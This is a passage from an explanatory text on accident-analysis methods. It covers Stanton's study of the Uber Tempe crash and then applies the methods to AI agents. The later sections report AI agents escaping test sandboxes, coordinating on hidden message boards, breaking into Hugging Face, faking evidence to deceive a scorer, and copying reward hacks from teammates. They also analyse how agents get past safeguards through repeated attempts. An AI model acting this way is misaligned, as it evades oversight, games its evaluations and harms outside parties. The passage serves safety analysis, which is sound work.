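Stanton added two levels to the AcciMap's usual six, one for national committees and one for international influences. In the journal version of the study, he and his co-authors count 19 people, organisations and objects that could have influenced the crash, and 39 decisions, actions and events on the map. These range from the lack of international standards to the location of a homeless shelter that Herzberg was apparently walking towards.

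The CAST analysis lists flaws in control at each level. It is the only one of the five to include Volvo's decision to let Uber switch off the emergency braking. Stanton concluded from it that the failures mainly involved control and, to a lesser extent, feedback.

The table compares some of the causes in the five diagrams.

| Cause | Fault tree | Bow tie | HFACS | AcciMap | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
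| Operator watches a show on her phone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volvo's emergency braking is off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator is complacent about the automation | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Operator is alone in the car | Yes | No | Partly, as too many tasks for one person | Yes | No |
| Software misclassifies Herzberg | No | Only as a recovery barrier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules or standards for testing are missing | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
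| Companies compete to be first | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Volvo lets Uber switch off the braking | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The same team drew all five diagrams from the same evidence, so these differences come from the methods or from how the team used them. An analyst can write "the software misclassifies the pedestrian" in a fault tree, so a tree that omits the self-driving software from a self-driving car crash is incomplete. Leaving out the lack of regulation is closer to a limit of the method, because it is hard to say how a law that nobody passed leads to a particular failure.

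The AcciMap covers eight levels of society but leaves out complacency, which the NTSB later treated as central. Stanton acknowledges that an AcciMap tends to highlight decisions more than the reasons for them, a weakness also seen with the misnamed cities.

The other three methods added little to this comparison. One was a timeline. Another, Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, marked seven of 13 functions as behaving abnormally. The third, which Stanton helped create, mapped tasks, information and social contacts as separate networks and marked 22 of their 61 points as broken.

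### How the methods scored

Stanton and two other human factors researchers, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker, rated the methods on four sets of criteria. They asked how many levels of the system each method covers, how many of seven principles about accidents it can represent, how sound it is, and how practical it is. The table shows some of their ratings for the five methods discussed here.

| | Fault tree | Bow tie | HFACS | AcciMap | CAST |
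|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System levels covered (of 6) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Accident principles covered (of 7) | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Evidence of reliability | High | Not rated | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| Evidence of validity | High | Not rated | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| Ease of use | Medium | Medium | High | High | Low |
| Time needed | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| Evidence of practical impact | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |

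AcciMap did best overall, and Stanton recommended it for the British project. The fault tree scored highest on reliability (whether different analysts or repeated attempts give similar results) and validity (whether the method finds the real causes). These ratings reflect published evidence about each method, not the accuracy of its analysis of this crash. The fault tree of this crash wasn't especially accurate.

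In the journal version, Stanton and his co-authors write that reliability and validity are arguably the most important methodological criteria. If so, the case for the fault tree is stronger than the overall result suggests. The study doesn't state how much weight each criterion received, so a reader with different priorities could reach a different recommendation from the same ratings. A company comparing investigations by ten different analysts might care most about reliability, while a government looking for gaps in its laws would care more about the levels covered.

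The criteria also favoured AcciMap from the start, because the system levels, the seven principles and AcciMap itself all come from Rasmussen. Stanton admits that AcciMap's high score on the principles is "no surprise". Its practical scores are less obviously determined by the choice of criteria, but they come from the judgment of three people who had just used the methods themselves and already knew some much better than others. They gave AcciMap the top rating for simplicity of interpretation, even though the study describes AcciMap's diagrams as "quite complex".

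Stanton helped create one of the eight methods, which is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't seem to have decided the result, because his method received a low rating for use on road accidents. A more serious limitation is that the study covered one crash and one team did all the analyses. Other teams might have drawn a better bow tie or a worse AcciMap. Researchers could test this by giving the same evidence to several teams for each method and counting how many of the causes in a later official report each team found.

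AcciMap failed only one of the seven principles, because it can't show the drift that Rasmussen described. None of the eight methods met all seven. Drift mattered in this crash. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one, and no single trip would have shown that the change was dangerous. Stanton's AcciMap shows that the operator was working alone, but not that she would previously have had a second person in the car. An investigator could add a dated box to record the decision, but it wouldn't show the pressures behind it.

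### The diagrams against the final report

Stanton wrote that new details were unlikely to change how the methods compared. That may be true of the ratings, but the final report contradicts several entries in the diagrams.

| In the 2019 study | What later or fuller evidence shows |
|---|---|
| The road had no lighting | Five of the six nearby street lights worked and lit Herzberg's path well enough |
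| The operator had to monitor Uber's tablet | She had not touched it for the last 19 minutes, and it had asked for nothing |
| Eight-hour shifts contributed to the distraction | She had been driving for about 45 minutes and showed no sign of fatigue |
| Uber switched off Volvo's braking to avoid an erratic ride | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands |
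| No standards existed for testing automated cars | SAE, an engineering standards body, had published testing guidelines in 2015 |
| Uber moved its tests to Arizona after a dispute in California | Uber had already been testing in Arizona for months |

Some of these errors came from the evidence then available. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet, and only the tablet's data showed otherwise. The NTSB said the street looked much darker on the car's video than it was. This may explain the mistake about the lighting.

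The analysts could have avoided other mistakes. Stanton's own timeline has the car leaving the garage at 21:14, only 44 minutes before the crash, so the length of the shift was a weak explanation. "No standards" was partly right, because the SAE guidelines set no performance criteria, but they were public and covered the training and oversight of operators. This matters for the remedy because a regulator could have required companies to follow the existing guidelines instead of waiting for new ones. The information about early tests in Arizona comes from a University of York course on FutureLearn, but Stanton could probably have known about the tests too, because his sources include a March 2018 *Guardian* article on Uber's secret programme there.

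The mistake about the braking affects the analysis most. The car had two emergency braking systems, Volvo's and Uber's. Uber switched off Volvo's because of the technical conflict, and held back its own because of false alarms. Stanton's study combines these into one decision, so a reader would look for one repair, but Uber had to make two. For the first, it changed the frequency of its radars and agreed with Volvo which system's commands would take priority. For the second, it removed the one-second wait from its own software.

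A fault tree based on the final report could keep the two systems apart:

- The car hits the pedestrian (AND gate)
  - She crosses in front of the car
  - Uber's software doesn't brake in time, because it recognises the danger too late
  - Volvo's emergency braking doesn't act, because Uber has switched it off
  - The operator doesn't take over in time, because she is looking at her phone

This tree is smaller than Stanton's, and there is evidence for each of its AND connections. When Uber ran its improved software in a simulation of the crash, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB's estimate that an attentive operator had two to four seconds to react supports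 the last branch.

Both simulations come from companies with an interest in the result, and Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, drove the same model of car at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly, which supports Volvo's result. Uber changed several parts of its software at once, so its simulation can't show whether keeping Herzberg's earlier positions would have been enough by itself.

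Organisational causes are as hard to fit into this tree as the staff cuts were to fit into the database company's tree. More checks of the recordings would only have made phone use less likely, and the lack of a safety manager is an even less direct cause of the crash. The better evidence corrected the branches for the software and the braking but didn't solve this problem.

It also undermines the main conclusion of Stanton's CAST analysis. The failures did involve control, but Uber's supervisors rarely looked at the information they had about their operators, which is a failure of feedback. Only people with access to Uber's records could have established this in 2019. But Stanton's timeline mentions the police's account of footage of the operator, so he knew a camera was recording her, and his control structure includes Uber's supervisors. An analyst following the method could have listed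 whether anyone watched the recordings as an open question, which would have been more useful than concluding that feedback was a smaller problem.

### A second bow tie with better evidence

Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli of the University of York drew a new bow tie in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (2023). They had the NTSB's final report, so their diagram helps distinguish the limits of the method from the limits of Stanton's evidence.

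The bow tie's top event is "pedestrian in the path of the AV" (the automated vehicle), and the threat is a pedestrian crossing a major road. This works better than "failure to detect pedestrian" because it lets detection appear as a barrier. The other preventive barriers include the software that predicts an object's path, the alert to the operator, the car's own braking or steering, and the operator's intervention. Volvo's emergency braking is on the right, among the barriers that could still reduce the harm.

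The operator appears on both sides of the bow tie, since she could have reacted when Herzberg first became visible or after Herzberg had entered the car's path. If the top event is the moment when the software first recognised that Herzberg was fully in the way, the barriers on the right had 1.2 seconds to work. The emergency services are also on the right, but the crash killed Herzberg before they could help. An analyst who sees how short that time was will spend most of the safety budget on the barriers on the left.

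The York team also shows why barriers were weak by attaching degradation factors to them: the suppressed warnings, the operator's distraction, the lack of monitoring by Uber and the removal of the second operator. Most of the barriers belong to Uber, not to the operator. Ryan Conmy and colleagues rightly warn against using that count to divide responsibility, because a useless barrier would count as much as one that nearly always works. The count does show who could have changed the most things before the crash.

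Even when drawn from the full report, the bow tie leaves out the missing regulation. Ryan Conmy and colleagues explain that analysts typically don't draw a barrier that doesn't exist. Volvo's braking and the second operator can appear because they existed until Uber removed them. Arizona never had a review process for tests with an operator on board, so there was no barrier to mark as broken. The 2019 and 2023 diagrams came from different teams with different evidence, and neither shows the gap in regulation, so the omission is probably due to the method.

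The York team suggests that the absence of regulation could count as a degradation factor. That would fit CCPS and EI's rules quite well, because a permit can't stop a car but can require a company to maintain the barriers that do. A missing rule is hard to notice, so an analyst could compare the diagram with the rules in stricter places. California already required a permit for such tests in 2018. After the crash, Pennsylvania published guidance that asked for either a second operator or extra training above 25 mph. The analyst could draw either requirement in dotted lines and ask whether it would have helped. The answer isn't obvious, because the NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether state rules make testing safer.

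Ryan Conmy and colleagues solved the problem differently, by adding a table that assigns each of the NTSB's findings to a person or organisation. They mark 11 of the 17 findings as having contributed to the crash, based on the NTSB's judgments. Three of the 11 concern gaps in regulation or law. The table is easy to read and covers what the bow tie misses, but it depends on investigators having already found the causes. Before a crash, an analyst would have to start from a list of everyone with a duty, such as regulators and suppliers, and ask what each should be doing.

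### Looking for patterns without a diagram

Macrae (2021), in *Learning from the failure of autonomous and intelligent systems*, analysed the same crash without any of these diagrams. He studied the public investigation reports using constant comparative analysis, a social science technique that sorts findings into categories and revises the categories as new findings come in. He identified five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with what people know) and cultural.

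According to Ryan Conmy and colleagues, Macrae's analysis points to pressure to deliver a working system, too much reliance on operators staying alert for long periods, and a tendency to put normal performance ahead of safety. It also points to slow learning, because Uber collected more data from its cars than it could review promptly. The five diagrams from 2019 show some of the pressure and the reliance on the operator, but not the slow learning.

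The final report gives a good example of a failure to learn. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. Its operators told investigators that they regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for this. The operators and trainers knew it happened, but the company didn't design the software to account for it.

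Macrae's categories could prompt an investigator to look for this kind of gap, since one of the five is "epistemic". But he derived them from this crash, so their good fit with it doesn't test them. They also don't show how one cause led to another, or which change would have saved Herzberg, so an investigator still needs something like the small fault tree. Someone drawing a control structure before the crash could have found the gap by adding an arrow from the operators to the software's designers and asking what information travelled along it.

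## When AI agents adapt, communicate and copy each other

An AI agent with a goal might try to get around its safeguards, unlike Uber's software, which misjudged where Elaine Herzberg was going but wasn't trying to get past the brakes or the operator. If a safeguard blocks one route, the agent can look for another and pass on what it finds to any agents it can reach. Analysts can still draw the resulting accident with any of the three models, but they can no longer predict it well by giving each safeguard a fixed failure probability.

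### Repeated attempts

Suppose a safeguard misses a share p of all attempts, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A safeguard that misses 1% of attempts will let at least one of 300 through with a probability of 95%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent that sends the same command to a fixed access rule 300 times will get the same answer every time. The formula underestimates the chance of success for an agent that learns from each refusal. If the agent's chance of success starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every failure, it needs only 68 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

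The database company's fault tree assumes that the agent gives up after one refusal. The agent issues about 150 wrong delete commands a year, and each has a 2% chance of passing both the access rule and the reviewer. If the agent instead rewords a refused command and tries again, with a fresh 2% chance each time, the total grows quickly:

| Attempts before the agent stops | Chance that one gets through | Deletions a year |
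|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3 |
| 2 | 4% | 6 |
| 10 | 18% | 27 |

Adding safeguards helps less if an agent can get past them one at a time. If two independent safeguards each miss 1% of attempts, an agent that has to pass both in the same attempt has a 3% chance of succeeding within 300 attempts. If it can get past one, keep that access and then work on the other, its chance is 80%. A fault tree multiplies the two miss rates, which is correct only if the agent has to start again on each attempt.

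### Attack trees

Security analysts have long had a diagram for opponents who choose how to attack. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down with AND and OR nodes, as in a fault tree, but the calculations are different. If each step has a cost, an AND node costs the sum of its steps, and an OR node costs the same as its cheapest option.

In one of Schneier's examples, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the attacker would switch to another method, presumably hiring thugs to make threats.

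Accidental causes don't replace one another like this. If the company's agent stopped misreading instructions, mistaken clean-up steps wouldn't become more common as a result.

Much of the fault tree method carries over to attack trees. Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga formally compare the two in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* and find similarities in structure but differences in the metrics and how analysts calculate them. Minimal cut sets become minimal attacks. In an example from *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025), a thief who wants a PIN can either steal a notebook or intercept transactions and exploit weak encryption, so there are two minimal attacks, one with a single step and one with two. Analysts can also put accidents and attacks in one diagram, and *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) surveys the methods. The database company's fault tree left out the person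 who plants false instructions in the agent's files, and a joint diagram could include that person.

An attack tree still needs a realistic picture of the attacker. Schneier advises considering the attacker's skill, access, money and willingness to take risks, and expecting these to change over time. They are hard to estimate for an AI agent, and a new model version can change them overnight. An agent under test also has no reason to pursue a break-in for its own sake, so a better goal to put at the top of the tree is "the agent gets a passing score without doing the task". Breaking into another company's computers is one route to that goal.

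### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit security flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to be isolated, and had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag to prove it had succeeded. Between 10 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

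OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been sharing an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

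Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 such tasks among the test's 898, and they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

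OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive slightly differently. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and METR thinks the scorer mattered more. The difference matters for the remedy because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents from investigating the scorer. But METR had only six days on site and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the reading. METR didn't check these classifications in detail, so the ranking of motives is less certain than the finding that most agents had both.

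OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes several earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared service for installing software, which also hosted the board. OpenAI repaired the service, wiping the board in the process, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

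By 8 July, the agents had built a new board. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

### What the three diagrams would record

A fault tree of the incident might look like this:

- Agents under test break into another company's systems (AND gate)
  - An agent tries to get in
  - OpenAI's isolation doesn't keep the agent off the internet
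  - The other company's defences don't keep it out
  - Nobody at OpenAI stops the run in time (OR gate)
    - No alert reaches anyone
    - Somebody gets an alert and lets the run continue

In a bow tie, the hazard would be a group of agents that can exploit security flaws, running with some safeguards switched off. The top event would be an agent reaching the internet without permission. The sandbox and network limits belong on the left. Hugging Face's defences and OpenAI's monitoring belong on the right, provided somebody acts on an alert. OpenAI has monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests, so the monitoring barrier would be black.

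Most of the attack ended early on 12 July because many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. An analyst following the "No Miracles" rule in NASA's handbook would not be allowed to count the simultaneous stop as a barrier.

The Swiss cheese model is most useful for analysing OpenAI's own decisions. The advice on 27 June to let the run continue looks like an active failure. The latent conditions include the unsolvable tasks and the decision to test without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products. Another is that the leaders who handled the July outage had not heard what the internal team saw in May.

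The three diagrams would each be accurate and suggest sensible repairs, but someone who had drawn them in June would probably have missed three things.

One is communication between the agents. Participation among the agents on the board jumped from about 20% to over 90% once one agent had confirmed a way of reading Hugging Face's files, so "an agent tries to get in" was not a separate, low-probability event in each run, as it might seem. Models can make the same mistakes without any contact, but here a single discovery changed what hundreds of other agents did. A beta factor estimated from earlier, isolated runs would not have included this effect.

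The Swiss cheese model also leaves out the incentive created by the scoring. In the model, nothing searches for the holes, but these agents had a reason to search and could keep searching for days. Part of that reason was a false belief about the scorer, which an analyst could have missed even after listing every real feature of the test.

It was also a mistake to assume that agents without a direct link couldn't leave each other notes. The agents built their first board in May with a shared login that OpenAI had given them, and they didn't need to exploit any flaw. METR understands that the installation service's makers never designed it to keep users' activity apart, so the software met its specification. Even an STPA control structure would have shown the danger only if somebody had drawn the service as a channel between agents.

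The repair in July shows the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the fault, but that the agents soon recreated the board through a completely different mechanism. On a bow tie, the repair would have changed the barrier from red to green. Unlike a repaired valve, which normally works until it wears out, a repaired sandbox may still have holes that nobody has found.

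In these tests, the combination of unsolvable tasks, persistence and messages from other agents was not especially unlikely. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, some agents could run for days, improvised message boards had been appearing since May, and tens of thousands of agents were running at once. OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" in which these factors happened to coincide, which may be a fair description for its public products.

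### Cheating that spreads between agents

The incident shows that agents can draw each other into an attack, but not how much of this happened because they saw others attacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this influence in 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments involved about 20,000 agents if each agent is counted again in every round it played, as Vaid does, and closer to 12,000 separate agents.

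Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A fault tree based on tests of single agents would therefore give a misleading estimate of roughly one cheat in a team of 16. There is about a 69% chance that at least one of the 16 cheats in the first round, and if the system accepts that cheat and everyone sees it, we can expect about 15 to cheat in the next.

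An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. In bow-tie terms, the reviewer was an excellent barrier against each bad submission but a poor one against the spread of the idea.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, but they were less effective once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. In that case, 82% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the record didn't label the cheat. Vaid attributes this to agents treating acceptance as permission. Similarly, during the Hugging Face attack, an agent paused because it thought that running code there was unauthorised, but it continued after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

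To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted a single cheater in each. Each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying may not explain the whole gap, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will also tempt its neighbours. The experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are stronger evidence of cause and effect.

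The results also varied widely. On a second problem in the network experiment, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the result doesn't show that one company has solved the problem. That study also found that small models trained to cheat could pass the habit to stronger ones through shared code and memory. An analyst can conclude that cheating can spread between agents, but shouldn't copy 44% or 94% into a fault tree for a different model and task.

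### Where the older methods still hold

Many AI failures don't involve agents working around safeguards. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe an agent that misunderstands an instruction in its first step and gets stuck in an endless loop. The mismatched data formats that Shah and colleagues found are another example. An ordinary fault tree suits such cases well, and an analyst who treats every such error as an attempt to evade safeguards will waste a lot of time. Nobody has a reliable count of how many incidents do involve such attempts.

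Layers still make it harder for an agent to get through, and repeated attempts give the defenders more chances to catch it. With only the earlier safeguard, which misses 1% of attempts, an agent has a 95% chance of getting through within 300 attempts. If an added alarm notices 5% of the blocked attempts and somebody stops the agent at the first alarm, its chance of ever getting through is about 17%, however many attempts it is willing to make.

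OpenAI also offers some evidence that layers help. After the incident, it measured how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that its standard product setup could reduce this more than a hundredfold. Running many agents can offset some of that reduction. If the share of agents that misbehave fell from 5% to 0.05%, a run of 10,000 would still contain about five, and one may be enough if it can post its method on a board.

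OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is less convincing because OpenAI improved the monitoring with knowledge of the incident.

### Adjustments to the diagrams

The simplest change is to write down how many attempts each probability covers. "The access rule permits a wrong command: 0.1" should become "0.1 per attempt, and the agent stops after two refusals". The limit on attempts then becomes a safeguard the company can test. In the database example, lowering the limit from ten to two would prevent about 21 deletions a year.

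If an agent can gain by getting round a safeguard, the analyst can replace the basic event "agent misbehaves" with a small attack tree. For ExploitGym, the tree would include finding the answers, tampering with the scorer and faking the evidence. The analyst should also ask what the agent can do if its task is impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and to stop or ask for help, which gives them a legitimate alternative to cheating.

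Every place where one agent can leave something that another can read, such as a shared folder, log, memory or software service, belongs on the diagram as a possible common cause. A company can test whether its agents are isolated by giving a group of them an unsolvable task and checking whether they find each other. After every repair, it should leave the barrier white on the bow tie until it has repeated the test. For teams of agents that are supposed to share work, Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests, so that cheating is never recorded as success.

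Alerts need a person to respond to them and a deadline for doing so. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue. In CCPS and EI's terms, the rule provides the deciding and acting parts of an active barrier, which were missing in June.

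Investigators have to adjust too, because agents may have altered the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked entries, all apparently small tests of a method for deceiving the scorer. Developers should therefore keep logs where agents can't reach them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones to find out what motivated the agents and how those motives arose. Motives are harder to establish than mechanical faults, since an agent's written reasoning can leave out what drove it. Investigators can check a suspected motive by removing what may have prompted it, such as unsolvable tasks, then rerunning the test and counting how many agents still look for a way out.

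## Choosing a method and judging the finished analysis

The choice of method depends on the question somebody needs answered.

| Question | Method | When it is a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the event, and which repair would help most? | Fault tree | Nobody can count or test the basic events |
| Which safeguards need owners, and what happens after the event? | Bow tie | The main danger is that the safeguards affect each other |
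| Why did an incident get past the checks? | Layer-by-layer analysis with the Swiss cheese model | Nothing was supposed to check for the problem |
| Which commands and interactions are unsafe even if nothing breaks? | STPA before an accident, CAST after one | Somebody needs a probability |
| What did managers and regulators contribute? | AcciMap | The investigator needs to know what people believed |
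| How might an agent get round a safeguard? | Attack tree | The agent has nothing to gain by it |

Some questions aren't worth answering because the answer wouldn't change any decision. If the database company has already decided to make a copy before every deletion, it doesn't need a fault tree to find out whether deletions happen three or four times a year.

Larger analyses usually need more than one method, and the order matters because a calculation can only include causes that somebody has already found. Before an accident, a sensible first step is STPA, or at least its control structure. The analyst can then draw fault trees for the few scenarios where a number would change a decision, and look for causes that could make several safeguards fail together. The bow tie comes last because it assigns owners to the safeguards the company has decided to rely on.

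In the mislabelled database example, a control structure would show that the agent, the access rule and the reviewer all depend on one label. The fault tree then shows that wrong labels cause most of the permanent losses, which justifies paying for the extra copy. On the bow tie, that copy becomes a recovery barrier that a database engineer is responsible for testing.

After an accident, the investigator should first save the logs before they are deleted. The next steps are to build a timeline and then a small fault tree with OR gates, so that explanations the evidence has ruled out stay visible. The investigator can then ask why each layer failed to stop the event, and use CAST to find out what the people in charge knew and believed. Finally, the company should correct the diagrams it drew before the accident. If the cause wasn't on them, someone should find out why the first analysis missed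 it.

A small company with one agent and few permissions could probably manage with a one-page control structure and a bow tie.

### Missing branches

People who read a finished fault tree tend not to notice what it leaves out. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978. They showed three groups of college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start, and asked how many of every 100 such failures each branch would cause. One group saw the full tree, with six named causes and a branch for "all other problems". The other two groups each saw a tree with three of the six causes removed.

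The students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 of every 100 delays to "all other problems" and 39 to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. One of the shortened trees left out those three causes, so the students who saw it should have put 46.8 delays under "other". They put only about 16 there and attributed the other 31 or so to the battery, the fuel and the engine, which the tree still showed.

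In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. An incomplete tree can therefore distort both the ranking of the causes and the estimated chance of failure.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though even they didn't adjust fully.

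*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible reasons why people underestimate causes left out of a fault tree: the missing causes don't come to mind, the remaining branches are vague enough to absorb them, or people trust the tree to be complete. The remedy depends on the reason, because a warning that the tree may be incomplete could reduce misplaced trust but wouldn't help anyone think of the missing causes.

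The problem is probably worse for AI agents than it was in these experiments, which were about cars. Everybody in them knew roughly how a car works, and the mechanics had seen hundreds that wouldn't start, whereas few people have seen that many agents delete a database. However, the experiments only tested people reading the trees, and the analysts who build them may search harder for causes. A reviewer at the database company can guard against the effect by writing down ten ways to lose the data before looking at the tree, then checking whether all ten are on it.

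### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

Since the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has organised exercises in which separate teams analyse the same system. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) covers four of these exercises, on system reliability, common cause failures, human reliability and sequences of events. In the common cause exercise, the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), ten teams analysed the backup water supply of the Grohnde nuclear reactor in Germany.

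The most detailed results come from a later project on a chemical plant. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, compared seven teams that each analysed the same ammonia store between 1998 and 2001. The teams included government bodies, research institutes and a consultancy. They received the same documents, visited the plant and agreed on some common assumptions.

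Six of the teams calculated how often each of several accidents would happen. Their estimates were closest for the rupture of a refrigerated pipe, where the highest was about six times the lowest. For the loading arm that connects a truck to the plant, the highest was 14,000 times the lowest, with one team expecting the arm to break or come loose about once in 500 years and another about once in seven million years.

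Lauridsen and colleagues traced the differences to fairly ordinary choices. One team counted only 10 metres of a pipe, while others counted nearly a kilometre. Some teams allowed for equipment in use for only part of the year, and others didn't. Teams also used different tables of failure rates, or took different numbers from the same table. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the scenario definitions and the assumptions behind them were probably the largest source of uncertainty.

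The same thing could easily happen at the database company. Suppose two analysts work from the same logs. One assumes that the agent gives up after a refused command and estimates three deletions a year. The other assumes that it rewords the command up to nine times and estimates 27. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. To settle the difference, someone has to find out what the agent does after a refusal, because more data on the reviewer wouldn't help.

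The ammonia teams agreed more on how to rank the accidents by likelihood than on the absolute numbers. All six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank least likely, and four ranked a break between the ammonia ship and its unloading arm most likely. This supports using fault trees to compare risks even when the absolute numbers are poor, although the other two teams would have spent the safety budget on a different accident first.

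The seventh team counted how many independent things had to go wrong before each accident could happen, instead of calculating frequencies, and its ranking was nearly the opposite of the others. The truck's tank, last on every other team's list, was among its most likely accidents, and the ship's unloading arm was among its least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues blame the method, which counted barriers without accounting for how good they were. Anyone who compares two bow ties by counting the boxes makes the same mistake.

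The plant had no learned components, and the teams could draw on decades of failure records for pipes and tanks. Analysts of AI agents have fewer records, so there is little reason to expect them to agree more closely. However, tests on an agent are easier to repeat. The database company can plant hundreds of wrong commands in a month, whereas breaking hundreds of loading arms would be impractical. For frequent failures, the company could therefore get better estimates of failure rates than the chemical plant had.

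### Six models of one digital system

A more recent exercise is closer to AI because it involved software. In *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023), six organisations built fault trees of the same computer system, which shuts down a simplified, fictional nuclear plant in an emergency. All six started from the same invented failure data.

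Their first results still showed "extreme variability", mainly because they had grouped components differently when deciding which could fail together. Once the six agreed on a common grouping, their estimates of the probability that the shutdown signal would fail ranged only from 0.00024 to 0.00054.

This apparent improvement came from the teams agreeing on an assumption, which they had not shown to be true. The protection system had two halves, and the agreed models allowed both to fail from the same cause. When the teams instead assumed that the halves shared no causes of failure, the calculated probability fell by a factor of about a thousand or more, yet the results of the six models were still similar. Agreement between analysts is therefore weak evidence that they are right, especially if they settled the hardest question together beforehand.

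The teams also disagreed about software. Most assumed that if one copy of a program failed, practically all copies would. One team assumed this was much less likely, and software contributed very little to its result. An AI company that runs the same model as both agent and checker also has to decide how likely the two are to fail together, and that assumption could matter more than everything else in its fault tree.

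By contrast, the amount of detail in the models hardly affected the results, provided the assumptions were the same. Comparing the models also exposed plain mistakes, such as failure rates in the wrong units. So a company with money for one very detailed tree would probably do better to pay two analysts to build simple ones independently, then have them explain every large difference.

### The Reactor Safety Study

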